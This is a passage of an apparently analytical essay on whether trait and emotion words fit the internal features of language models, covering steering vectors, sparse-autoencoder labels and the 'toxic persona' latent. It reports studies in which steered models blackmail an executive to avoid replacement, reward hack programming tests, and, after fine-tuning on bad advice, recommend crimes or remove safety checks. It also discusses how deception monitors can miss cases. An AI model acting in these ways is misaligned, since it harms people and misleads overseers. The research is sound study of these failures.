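On its own, this could just mean that people describe attractive activities in attractive words. To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers split the activities into two halves, added a vector to the words describing one half, and had the model choose again. The "blissful" vector raised those activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would win about 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second.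 Across the 35 vectors tested, the better a vector had predicted the model's preferences, the more it shifted them in the expected direction (r = 0.85).

This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices, but much weaker evidence that the particular words matter. A judge model rated how pleasant each emotion is, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely the vectors tracked preference. The researchers conclude that pleasantness accounts for a large part of the link. If so, much of the link could be described with "pleasant" and "unpleasant" instead of 171 words, and the experiment gives little reason to think that the model is guided by bliss rather than some other agreeable state. Pleasantness also leaves some exceptions unexplained. The activity with the highest score, openly admitting uncertainty or possible error, hardly activated the "blissful" vector,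 while working on something "genuinely boring" activated it more than most activities did and scored only 1159.

The steering may also have been strong enough to confuse the model. In another test, the researchers asked the model to describe what it is like to help defraud the elderly, and added the "blissful" vector to the description of the activity. At strength 0.3 the model called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity", but at 0.5 it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. The preference test also used 0.5, so part of the shift may have come from the model losing track of what it was choosing between. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering can have this effect.

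### Blackmail, cheating and the limits of pleasantness

The steering results on misconduct are better evidence for the individual words. In one scenario, the model plays an AI system at a company. It learns from emails that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version was too aware of being tested to ever attempt blackmail. They also gave the released version programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it reward hacked, meaning it wrote code that passed the tests without doing the task. The table gives the rates of blackmail and of reward hacking on one of the programming tasks, at a steering strength of 0.05.

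| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Pleasantness can't explain the blackmail results. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model's reasoning then showed few moral qualms. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail at low strengths but reduced it at higher ones, where the model told the whole company about the affair, apparently because strong anger interfered with bargaining. "Desperate" and "sad" are both unpleasant, but steering towards them had opposite effects. Someone who knew the word "desperate" and how desperate people behave would have predicted that vector's effect better than someone who knew only that it was unpleasant.

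A description without an emotion word might also have supported the prediction. The "desperate" vector also became more active when the model detected that it had used up much of its token budget with work still to do, and when its code kept failing the tests. "The goal is slipping out of reach and there is little time left" covers both these cases and the blackmail scenario without attributing an emotion to anyone. When the model was steered towards "desperate" on the programming task, its transcript showed no sign of emotion, which fits this plainer description at least as well as it fits the word "desperate". As with "deceitfulness", only cases where the two descriptions lead to different predictions could decide between them.

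The geometry of the vectors is less informative. In a principal component analysis of the 171 vectors, the first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and roughly separated calm states from agitated ones. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the components correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for arousal. Psychologists have long arranged human emotions along these two dimensions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because they expect that a simple embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers according to their meaning, might show a similar structure if given the stories, or even just the emotion words.

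### 240 traits and an axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied character in roughly the way the emotion study examined emotions. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their main list had 275 roles, such as "bard" and "consultant", but they also ran the procedure on 240 traits drawn up with Claude Sonnet 4.

For each trait, a language model responded to a single prompt by writing five pairs of opposed instructions, 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a rubric for a judge to score each answer from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present). For "impolite", one instruction is to be impolite or harsh, and its partner is to stay polite and respectful even when giving a true opinion. If the language model treated "generous" as meaning only giving money away, that narrow meaning would shape the instructions, questions and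 rubric, and the judge's scores would not reveal the problem.

One component stood out in a principal component analysis of the trait vectors, with traits like "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. Lu and colleagues take it to measure how much a persona resembles the Assistant, the helpful character that companies train their models to play. The roles gave a similar first component, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other, and that component was nearly the same in all three models. The remaining role components were harder to interpret. In Qwen and Llama, the second seemed to run from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals like the teenager and the procrastinator, while in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones. The proposed names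 for the third have question marks in the paper, for example "Empathetic ↔ Blunt?".

The researchers use words both to determine which directions they compute and to name the components, which they do by looking at which words lie at the extremes. Lu and colleagues say that they chose these names mostly by inspection, and that a more rigorous account would need steering experiments and quantitative tests.

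They did run such tests on one direction, the Assistant Axis, and they didn't need a trait word to define it. They took the average activation when the model answers as itself and subtracted the average over all the roles it had fully adopted:

Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default Assistant − mean of the role vectors

Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace. Steering towards it reduced harmful answers when the prompt gave the model an evil character to play. When the researchers kept the activation from falling below a typical value along the axis, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers and did no worse on four tests of ability.

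This is the clearest case among these studies of a direction that matters for conduct but that no trait word defines. The researchers still used role names to produce the texts on one side of the subtraction, and the default Assistant on the other side was itself trained towards helpfulness and honesty. But an eliminativist could fairly point out that the description "the difference between answering as usual and playing a part" mentions no virtue or vice. In Qwen, the traits "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" lie towards the Assistant end. These words add to the description of the axis, but the researchers didn't need them to find it.

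### What choosing the word settles

Two sets of texts almost always produce different average activations, so a contrastive search will almost always find a vector. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the same method would give vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and they don't claim that emotions have a special status among the concepts the model represents.

A word also doesn't determine a single direction. When the emotion researchers used dialogues instead of stories, they got one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles, though the two sets had much the same internal geometry. Sun and Zhang likewise got partly different vectors for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects from other players. "The altruism direction" therefore means the direction obtained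 from a particular set of texts, and no one could recover it from the word alone.

A vector may fail outside the kind of text that produced it, as happened in one experiment in the emotion study. The vectors described so far follow the emotion that matters for the next few words. They don't stay active throughout a conversation, and they respond to the emotions of the user and fictional characters as well as the Assistant's. To test whether the model also keeps a lasting record of how a speaker feels, the researchers had dialogues written in which a character has an emotion but hides it or talks about something else. They then trained a classifier to pick the right emotion out of 15 from the activations. On dialogues it hadn't seen, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the natural documents that most activated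 the classifier's directions had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues, and they did not treat its accuracy as evidence of a lasting emotional state.

This failure matters for claims about character because traits are supposed to last. Goldenberg and Gross, who are psychologists of emotion, make a related point in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026). They think the vectors are better described as representations of what emotion words mean than as states that function as emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and persists for a while, and they think nothing comparable happens in Claude. They also find it suspicious that each emotion has one consistent vector, because brain studies mostly find that the same emotion looks different from one occasion to the next.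 Their second objection is less convincing, since an average over 1,200 stories is a single vector however much the stories vary. The first is harder to answer, though Sofroniew and colleagues had already argued that a model can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to, and so may not need a persistent state.

A vector can also have effects that don't match its word. Sun and Zhang made a vector for forgiveness and used it in games where another player had already wronged the model. Steering towards forgiveness raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every game, but in several, including a game of trust after a betrayal, the model's choices became less forgiving. The steered model talked at length about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious $30 or so. The result comes from one small model, but it shows that judging by wording can confirm a label that doesn't match the behaviour.

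### A dispute from personality psychology

Personality psychologists have also started from lists of words. The lexical hypothesis holds that everyday language has words for the differences in character that matter most to people, so the dictionary is a sensible place to look for them. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected nearly 18,000 English words for personal characteristics. Later psychologists shortened the list, had people rate themselves and others on the remaining words, and used factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis, to see which ratings rise and fall together. This work led to the "Big Five" traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

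The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade objected that the factors might reflect the raters' vocabulary. Someone who remembers a colleague as friendly may also rate him as generous because the words are close in meaning, even if he never saw the man give anything away. In a 1980 paper, they compared how often kinds of behaviour occurred together when observers recorded them on the spot, how closely they were associated in ratings made later from memory, and how similar people judged the words to be. The ratings from memory resembled the similarity of the words more than they did the recorded behaviour. D'Andrade had earlier recovered much of a well-known set of factors just by asking people how similar the trait words were, without having them rate anyone.

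Their critics replied that the records of behaviour were too limited for the comparison, and that words may be close in meaning because the behaviours they describe occur together. Later research also found that ratings of conscientiousness predict grades and performance at work, which would be surprising if the ratings reflected only vocabulary. But the objection was mainly to the account of how traits relate to each other, and a rating can be informative about a person even if that account is wrong.

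The same distinction applies to models. The two dimensions of the emotion vectors and the first component of the trait vectors are maps, and the objection applies to them more strongly than it did to people, because the language model that wrote the stories and produced the activations already knows what the words mean. Someone who had never used a chatbot could sort "conscientious, methodical, calm" from "flippant, mercurial, bitter". The steering results are a different kind of evidence, because how similar "desperate" is to "sad" doesn't determine how often a model will resort to blackmail. Word meanings alone also can't explain where a model falls on a map. Lu and colleagues found that Gemma's default Assistant was closest to traits like "calm" and "methodical", while Llama's was closest to traits like "patient" and "diplomatic".

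### A test that would separate the two

Shweder and D'Andrade's comparison suggests what to do. Take a few dozen trait words and, for every pair, record three numbers: how similar people judge the words to be (M, for meaning), how closely their vectors align (V), and how strongly the corresponding behaviour goes together across many models, or many differently trained versions of one model (B). Then ask whether V still predicts B once M has been allowed for. The partial correlation measures this:

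r(V,B given M) = [r(V,B) − r(V,M) · r(B,M)] / √[(1 − r(V,M)²)(1 − r(B,M)²)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors follow word meaning closely, r(V,M) = 0.8, and behaviour follows it moderately, r(B,M) = 0.5. If r(V,B) is 0.4, the partial correlation is zero, and the vectors give no information about behaviour beyond what the word meanings give. If r(V,B) is 0.6, the partial correlation is about 0.38, and the vectors reflect something about how the model behaves that isn't in the words.

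The behaviour has to be countable, such as dollars given or tests tampered with. If a judge model scored answers for "generosity" and "kindness", the meanings of those words would influence its ratings, just as they influenced people's ratings from memory in 1980. The forgiveness experiment shows how far such ratings can differ from what the tested model chose.

Nobody seems to have run the whole test on a model, but some studies have run parts of it. Sofroniew and colleagues compared their first two components with human ratings of emotions in general, so those ratings are evidence about V and M. The steering experiments cover a handful of emotions and a few kinds of misconduct. Sun and Zhang measured choices as well as words, but for only a few traits in a single model.

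Even a zero would be harder to interpret for a model than it was for people. People don't get their temperament from the meanings of words, but a model learned how to behave from the same text that taught it what the words mean. If it has read that desperate people do reckless things, desperation and recklessness may go together in its behaviour for that reason. The map would then reflect the vocabulary and still be correct about the model. The informative cases would be pairs of traits that occur together in a model's behaviour although the words have little meaning in common, or that occur separately although the words are nearly synonyms.

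## How far tests support a trait label

Researchers tested the vectors for "desperate" and "altruistic" by steering with them. Nobody does this for most latents in a large dictionary, so the only evidence for a label like "deceptive" is often its auto-interpretation score. Since 2023, several groups have checked how well a good score supports a label. They mostly studied labels for ordinary things, such as days of the week, so applying their results to character words takes some care.

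### Good scores from untrained models

Before training, a language model's matrices contain random numbers, and it can't write a sentence. If the features of such a model got auto-interpretation scores as good as those of a trained model, a good score alone couldn't be evidence of anything a model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

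They used Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and compared each trained model with three untrained versions. The first had the model's actual starting values. For the second, they replaced every trained matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token appeared, so the embeddings for "lie" in two different sentences were unrelated.

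Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on all these versions, sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels and score them by fuzzing. They report the scores as AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest Pythia, the scores of the trained and untrained versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and untrained versions was larger in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic, in which the scores distinguished a trained single-layer model from a random one.

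An untrained model probably gets its well-labelled features from the text. Any one passage contains only a few of the many things that language can mention. Suppose z is a long list of such things, nearly all of them zero for a given passage, and the model receives x = Dz, where D is a matrix that squeezes the list into fewer dimensions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

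Wx = (WD)z

The list z hasn't changed, but its items now lie along different directions, and an SAE may still be able to find them. Heap and colleagues use toy models to show that this could happen, and also that random networks might make their inputs look sparser than they were. They don't claim to know which effect matters more.

An untrained Pythia model could have a latent that is active on the word "liar". The label "references to liars" would be correct and score well even though the model can't lie, because the label describes a pattern in the input text that persists after the model's random weights transform it. A "deceptive" latent in a trained model might score well for the same reason.

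A second measurement helps to tell the cases apart. Heap and colleagues took the texts that most activated each latent and worked out what share p_t of its total activity fell on each token t. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A latent that is active only on "liar" has an entropy of 0. If its activity were spread evenly over 16 tokens, the entropy would be 4 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the untrained models, whose features didn't become more complex in later layers.

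A trait label needs both a good score and a latent that is active on a wide spread of tokens. An untrained model is unlikely to have a latent that is active on passages about deceit with few words in common, so a high score for "deceit" means more than a high score for "references to liars". High token entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control's latents also had high entropy and their labels scored about as well as guesses. If a latent responds to only one or two words, those words are probably a better label.

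In the revised version of their paper, Heap and colleagues say that average scores can't show whether the features reflect something the model learned to compute, and they recommend routine comparisons with random models. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that random baselines did nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90).

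None of this affects the steering experiments on blackmail, since a random model can't write a blackmail letter in the first place.

### Dictionaries that divide the same activity differently

A label can accurately describe a latent that exists only because of the dictionary's size. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, as happened with "San Francisco" in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that bigger dictionaries aren't getting closer to a final list. They define a canonical set of units as unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit can be broken into smaller ones.

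To test for completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. For each latent they first measured how closely its direction w matched the nearest direction u_j in the smaller dictionary:

max over j of (w · u_j) / (‖w‖ ‖u_j‖)

A value of 1 means the two directions are the same. Adding a latent with a value below 0.7 tended to improve the smaller SAE's rebuilt activations, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Above 0.7, the addition tended to make them worse, because the SAE now counted the same thing twice. Leask and colleagues found many latents of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete as well as coarser.

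Researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. A latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Larger dictionaries also combine things that smaller ones keep separate. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that each picture activates one latent instead of two. Training penalises the total activity of the latents, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no new information.

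Character words can run into the same problem. Suppose a model represents three ways of misleading people (a false statement, a forged document and a silence) and three motives (greed, fear and kindness). In a small dictionary, a story about a man who forges a will to get the house activates two latents, "forged document" and "greed". In a larger dictionary, it activates a single latent for forging documents out of greed. The larger dictionary has nine latents, one for each combination of method and motive, so greed is split across three of them and has no latent of its own. One researcher could report that the model has a greed feature and another that it has none, even though both studied the same activations.

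The presence or absence of a latent labeled "greed" in a dictionary therefore can't settle, for either side, whether greed is one of the model's own categories. The eliminativist has also lost the fixed list of units that was supposed to replace talk of character. Leask and colleagues aren't sure that canonical units exist at all, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. A researcher who wants to find out whether a model flatters people will prefer a dictionary in which flattery is easy to see, so the word "flattery" will influence which units she uses as well as what she calls them.

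She could avoid this by using a benchmark to choose the dictionary, if the benchmarks were good enough. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard tests and found that two of them, in their usual settings, shouldn't be used to evaluate SAEs. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed, and worse at telling good SAEs from bad ones.

Absorption is a related problem, and probably a more serious one for trait labels. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for deception in general and another for tax fraud. A text about tax fraud should activate both. But the SAE incurs a smaller penalty if the direction for tax fraud already includes what it shares with deception, because one active latent can then represent what would otherwise take two. The "deception" latent learns to stay at zero on tax fraud while still responding to other kinds of deception.

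Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measure this for a general latent p and a more specific latent c with the probability

P(p is active | c is active)

If "tax fraud" is active on 200 texts and "deception" is active on only 30 of them, the value is 0.15, but it should be close to 1. They also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the general latent stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. Both forms systematically damaged the hierarchies in their study. Their SAEs were trained on images, with examples like tennis and tennis rackets, so the damage may be more or less severe for language.

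A gap of this kind is hard to notice because the texts that most activate the "deception" latent all seem to fit its label, and a random sample of other texts will rarely include tax fraud. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that many features with a clear meaning often fail to activate on new texts similar to those that do activate them. Human raters confirmed the similarity. Absorption could explain some of these failures.

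A gap in a "deception" latent can matter more than one in the Golden Gate Bridge latent, where the result is a few missed mentions of the bridge. If a company relies on a "deception" latent to monitor a model that prepares tax returns, the latent could miss the kind of deception the company needs to catch. The company can't rule out gaps by testing every kind of deception, because there is no complete list.

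However, the word may still fit the direction when it doesn't fit the latent. The activation for a text about tax fraud could have a large component along the "deception" direction while the "deception" latent reads zero, because the "tax fraud" direction has absorbed that component. A researcher who measured the activation along the "deception" direction might then find the deception. So absorption is a stronger reason to distrust the readings of a latent with a trait label than to think that the model doesn't represent the trait.

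### Texts chosen to refute a label

The most direct way to test a label is to look for texts on which it's wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) did this for the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2. It sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

They treated each label E as standing for a set of words and phrases, written ⟦E⟧. The label then amounts to a claim that can be false in two ways:

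the neuron is active on q if and only if q is in ⟦E⟧

To look for cases where the neuron should be active but isn't, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each one. They checked these sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. To look for the opposite error, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those passages fit the label.

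On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the cases that fit its label (precision), and 50% of the cases that activated it fit the label (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, was active on Einstein's name but not on Stephen Hawking's.

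The labels had an average F1 of 0.56, where F1 is the standard way to combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R). Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the labels did carry some information about their neurons. But among these 300 neurons, the original simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help identify the better labels.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. The score used ten texts, of which five were the neuron's most active and five were random. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to 2000. A random text exposes the mistake only if it mentions 2001. If a fraction p of all texts do, the chance that at least one of the five does is

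1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the error. Texts that would expose a mistaken trait label could easily be rarer than that. For example, few random samples would include a text in which an honest witness gets the colour of a car wrong.

Using more neurons didn't help much. When Huang and colleagues trained a probe on 16 neurons with similar labels, F1 rose to 0.73, but a probe trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. They also tested for causal effects by running the model on one input with a neuron set to its value from another. For instance, if a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", setting it to its value for a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons had the effects their labels implied.

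These figures are now mostly of historical interest because they describe single neurons, not SAE latents. But the explanation of why high scores can miss errors also applies to any test that compares a latent's most active texts with random ones.

Huang and colleagues also point out that labels themselves often need explaining, since people disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003. This problem is worse for character words than for anything in their sample. Somebody has to decide what belongs in ⟦E⟧, and a finite list has to stand in for the whole set. The list for days of the week has seven members, but for "deceptive" a judge has to decide whether the word covers bluffing at poker, planning a surprise party, or telling a customer only true things in a misleading order. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests. That's reasonable for weekdays,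 but with "deceptive" it might remove the cases that would distinguish the trait from something simpler. Whoever decides which texts are deceptive also has to use the concept of deception, even if the aim is to show that the label is wrong.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) applied this kind of testing to SAE latents in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They say that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to miss when a latent responds to more than one thing. To catch such labels, they look for sentences that resemble the active ones but leave the latent inactive. These close negatives refuted labels more effectively and exposed biases in existing methods. They also improved the labels by structuring them as sets of components and using an explainer that revises its answer step by step.

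For a "deceptive" latent, the close negatives would include honest mistakes, jokes and actors speaking their lines. Distinguishing deception from these is a much harder test of the label than distinguishing it from unrelated text such as bus timetables. The component format could also show that a single word covers two things, such as contradictions in witness statements and advertisements for miracle cures. People easily see deceit in both, so one trait word can hide the difference.

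The closest thing to a test of a trait label may be a study of reasoning by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They examine latents that researchers chose for being more active on reasoning than on other text. Reasoning takes many forms, but cues such as "therefore" or "let me check" often accompany it. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the sparsity penalty can favour a stable cue like these over the varied activity that makes up the reasoning. To test a latent, they insert such tokens into other text and check whether it becomes active. They also use a language model to help find counterexamples.

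The same thing could happen with emotion and character labels. Remorseful people say "I'm so sorry", but a shop might also write it on a notice that it has run out of bread. If adding those words to the notice were enough to activate a "guilt and shame" latent, the latent would be responding to the phrase rather than the emotion. The label would be better supported if the latent stayed inactive on the notice but activated on a description of a man silently repairing a fence he drove into.

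How much harm a wrong label does also depends on the word. A researcher who trusts a "Golden Gate Bridge" label on a latent that responds to every red suspension bridge has the wrong object in mind. If she trusts a "deceptive" label on a latent that responds to contradictions, she may report that a model was deceiving a user when it was correcting him. The second mistake is an accusation against an agent, and people may retrain or withdraw the model because of it. Conversely, a "cautious" label on a latent that tracks polite phrasing could make a reckless model look safe.

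### What a latent does to the next layer

All these tests measure when a latent is active. Liu and Deng instead use the model's own matrices to study what a latent does. The share of latents that promote a coherent group of tokens depends heavily on their thresholds. For the larger of the two Gemma models, it was 50% with the loosest thresholds they tried and 10% with the strictest.

Many other latents matter because of what they do to attention, the part of a model that lets it draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. An attention head turns the current activation into a list of numbers called a query, and turns the activation at each earlier token into another list called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more the model draws on that token. Liu and Deng work out what each latent's direction adds to these lists. If latent i contributes q_i to the query and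 latent j contributes k_j to the key, then in a head that uses lists of length d, the strength of the match between the two latents is

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Liu and Deng call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention would go to ten latents. In the larger Gemma model, 54% of latents meet this standard, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. When Liu and Deng switched off a query specialist, the next layer's attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they switched off a comparable latent that wasn't one.

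A label based on activating texts can describe those texts correctly without indicating what the latent does. For example, a latent might activate when a character in a story lies, and make the next layer attend to the sentence where the narrator reported the facts. "Deception" may describe the activating texts well enough, but the latent's function is to retrieve information, and it might do the same when a character makes an honest mistake.

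Liu and Deng didn't compare their descriptions with labels from activating texts, so their work doesn't show how often the two kinds disagree. Their sorting of latents matched a judge model's verdicts about nine times in ten, but the judge was given the same kind of token list that the sorting was based on, and only had to decide whether the tokens had one coherent meaning. The closest thing to a rate of disagreement comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who compared pairs of labels by hand and found that most were similar or at least compatible. Two labels can differ without either being wrong, because one describes when a latent is active and the other describes what it does.

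In both Gemma models, latents with coherent token lists tended to play a smaller part in attention than other latents. In the early layers of Llama, however, latents that recognise particular input words could play a larger part. If the Gemma pattern holds more widely, the latents that are easiest to name contribute less to moving information between tokens, and an explanation that used only well-named features would leave out much of the mechanism. Explaining a model's flattery with a "sycophantic praise" latent, or replacing the word "flattery" with features, would then also require latents that nobody has a good name for.

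Liu and Deng's method still depends on the choice of dictionary. If a larger SAE splits one direction into two parts, each part's match with any key shrinks in proportion to its share of the direction, and fewer latents pass the threshold. They suggest this as one reason for the low figure in Llama, whose dictionary was twice the size of Gemma's. They also look only at attention in the next layer, so they would miss a latent whose main effect comes later.

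### From a bad label to a better one

When the label "deceptive" fails on a latent, the most likely explanation is that the word doesn't fit that latent. Similarly, when the label "days of the week" failed on "Thursday", it showed a mismatch between one phrase and one neuron, and gave no reason to doubt that days of the week exist. These failures are therefore little reason to conclude, as an eliminativist might, that character words have no place in a science of language models.

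Failures of trait labels would count against character concepts in particular only if trait labels failed more often than equally broad plain labels, and if correcting them produced plain labels. None of the studies above set out to compare trait labels with plain ones. The first condition seems quite likely to hold, as the eliminativist hopes, because trait labels involve more interpretation and the texts that would refute them are rarer. The second is much less certain.

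Suppose close negatives show that a "deceptive" latent is inactive on fraud and forgery, but active on padded CVs, exaggerated fishing stories, and a man's claim to know the prime minister. "Deceptive" was wrong, and the obvious correction is "boastful". The researcher has learned something about the latent, but her new label is still a character word. "Claims that make the speaker look more impressive than the facts allow" might be a better label if it predicts the latent's activity as well as "boastful" does. Whether it does depends on cases such as true boasts, and ruling out "deceptive" doesn't show how the latent responds to those.

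Better labelling methods don't settle this either. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert a latent's direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it, without collecting any texts that activate the latent. This avoids mistakes caused by unrepresentative texts. But the model still uses ordinary language and learned from people how to describe people, so it can call a latent "boastful" just as any other explainer can.

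## A feature chosen by its effects and named afterwards

OpenAI researchers chose the latent they call "toxic persona" from 2.1 million latents because of its effect on GPT-4o's answers, and only then asked what it represented. It is the best case for the scaffolding reading, the view that trait labels help researchers find and discuss features but that researchers could drop them without losing any explanation, because a label added only at the end should be easy to remove.

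### Bad advice and its side effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. AI safety researchers usually call a system "misaligned" when it acts against what its developers or users want.

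Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the original GPT-4o suggested things like freelance work. After fine-tuning on wrong answers about cars, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Answers with subtle mistakes, such as recommending aspirin before a sauna to prevent nosebleeds, led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

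The result is odd because the words for the training ("producing insecure code") are so different from the words for its outcome ("being generally evil"). Wang and colleagues concluded that everyday descriptions miss something about how fine-tuning changes a model, and they looked for it in the activations. This starting point strongly favors eliminativism.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

They trained an SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which is the model before its training as a chat assistant. Then they ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, both before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. For each latent i they computed

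Δ_i = mean activity of i after fine-tuning − mean activity of i before

They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models and numbered the latents from largest increase to smallest, so latent #10 has the tenth-largest. The number therefore gives a little information about the latent, unlike an ordinary index.

The researchers kept the 1,000 latents whose activation increased most. A latent can become more active without affecting anything, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and had a second copy of GPT-4o grade the answers for misalignment. They tested the 40 latents with the strongest effects again at 15 strengths. For each latent, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They then selected the ten that raised the misalignment score most. Subtracting these latents could also lower the score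 in the fine-tuned models. The researchers read the texts that activate the ten latents only after selecting them, with some help from auto-interpretation.

Latent #10 had the strongest effect of the ten. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers. OpenAI's shorter account for a wider audience, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but worked less well on the one fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

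The latent is also good at detecting misaligned models. Among the fine-tuned models in the main comparison, the increase in its activity separated the misaligned ones from the rest without error. But the researchers had ranked the latents on nine of those models, so models that played no part in the ranking are better evidence. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the misalignment score stayed at zero until a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. The activity of latent #10 had already risen when 5% was bad. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that was fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests and scored 0% for misalignment. In further tests, this model was more likely than before to remove safety checks and to state answers it could have got only from tools it didn't have.

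Some models showed the opposite mismatch. After fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text, they got fairly high misalignment scores while latent #10 was barely active. Their answers were often close to gibberish. One advised a user to keep a neighbour off his lawn by urinating on it every morning "to assert dominance". The researchers think this is a different phenomenon that the grader also scores as misalignment. The latent's activity therefore distinguished two kinds of bad answer that had both been called "misaligned", which is the kind of correction eliminativists expect from a mechanism.

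They can also point to an explanation of why bad advice activates the latent. Wang and colleagues added latent #10 to the original model and measured how well it predicted the answers in each training set. It got better at predicting every set of wrong advice and worse at almost every set of correct advice. Training on wrong advice can therefore reduce the model's error by turning the latent up. This explanation uses the word "wrong" but no word for character. However, it explains only why the latent rises. To explain why a model trained on wrong advice about car repairs recommends robbing a bank, we also need to know what else the latent does.

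### Five kinds of evidence for a name

Wang and colleagues give five kinds of evidence for the name "toxic persona". In the base model's training data, the latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real conversations with chatbots, it is most active on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions. Among jailbreaks, it is more active on those that ask the model to play a character without scruples. When the researchers steer GPT-4o with the latent, the model answers like a comic-book villain. The tokens the latent promotes include "killing", "attackers" and "executions".

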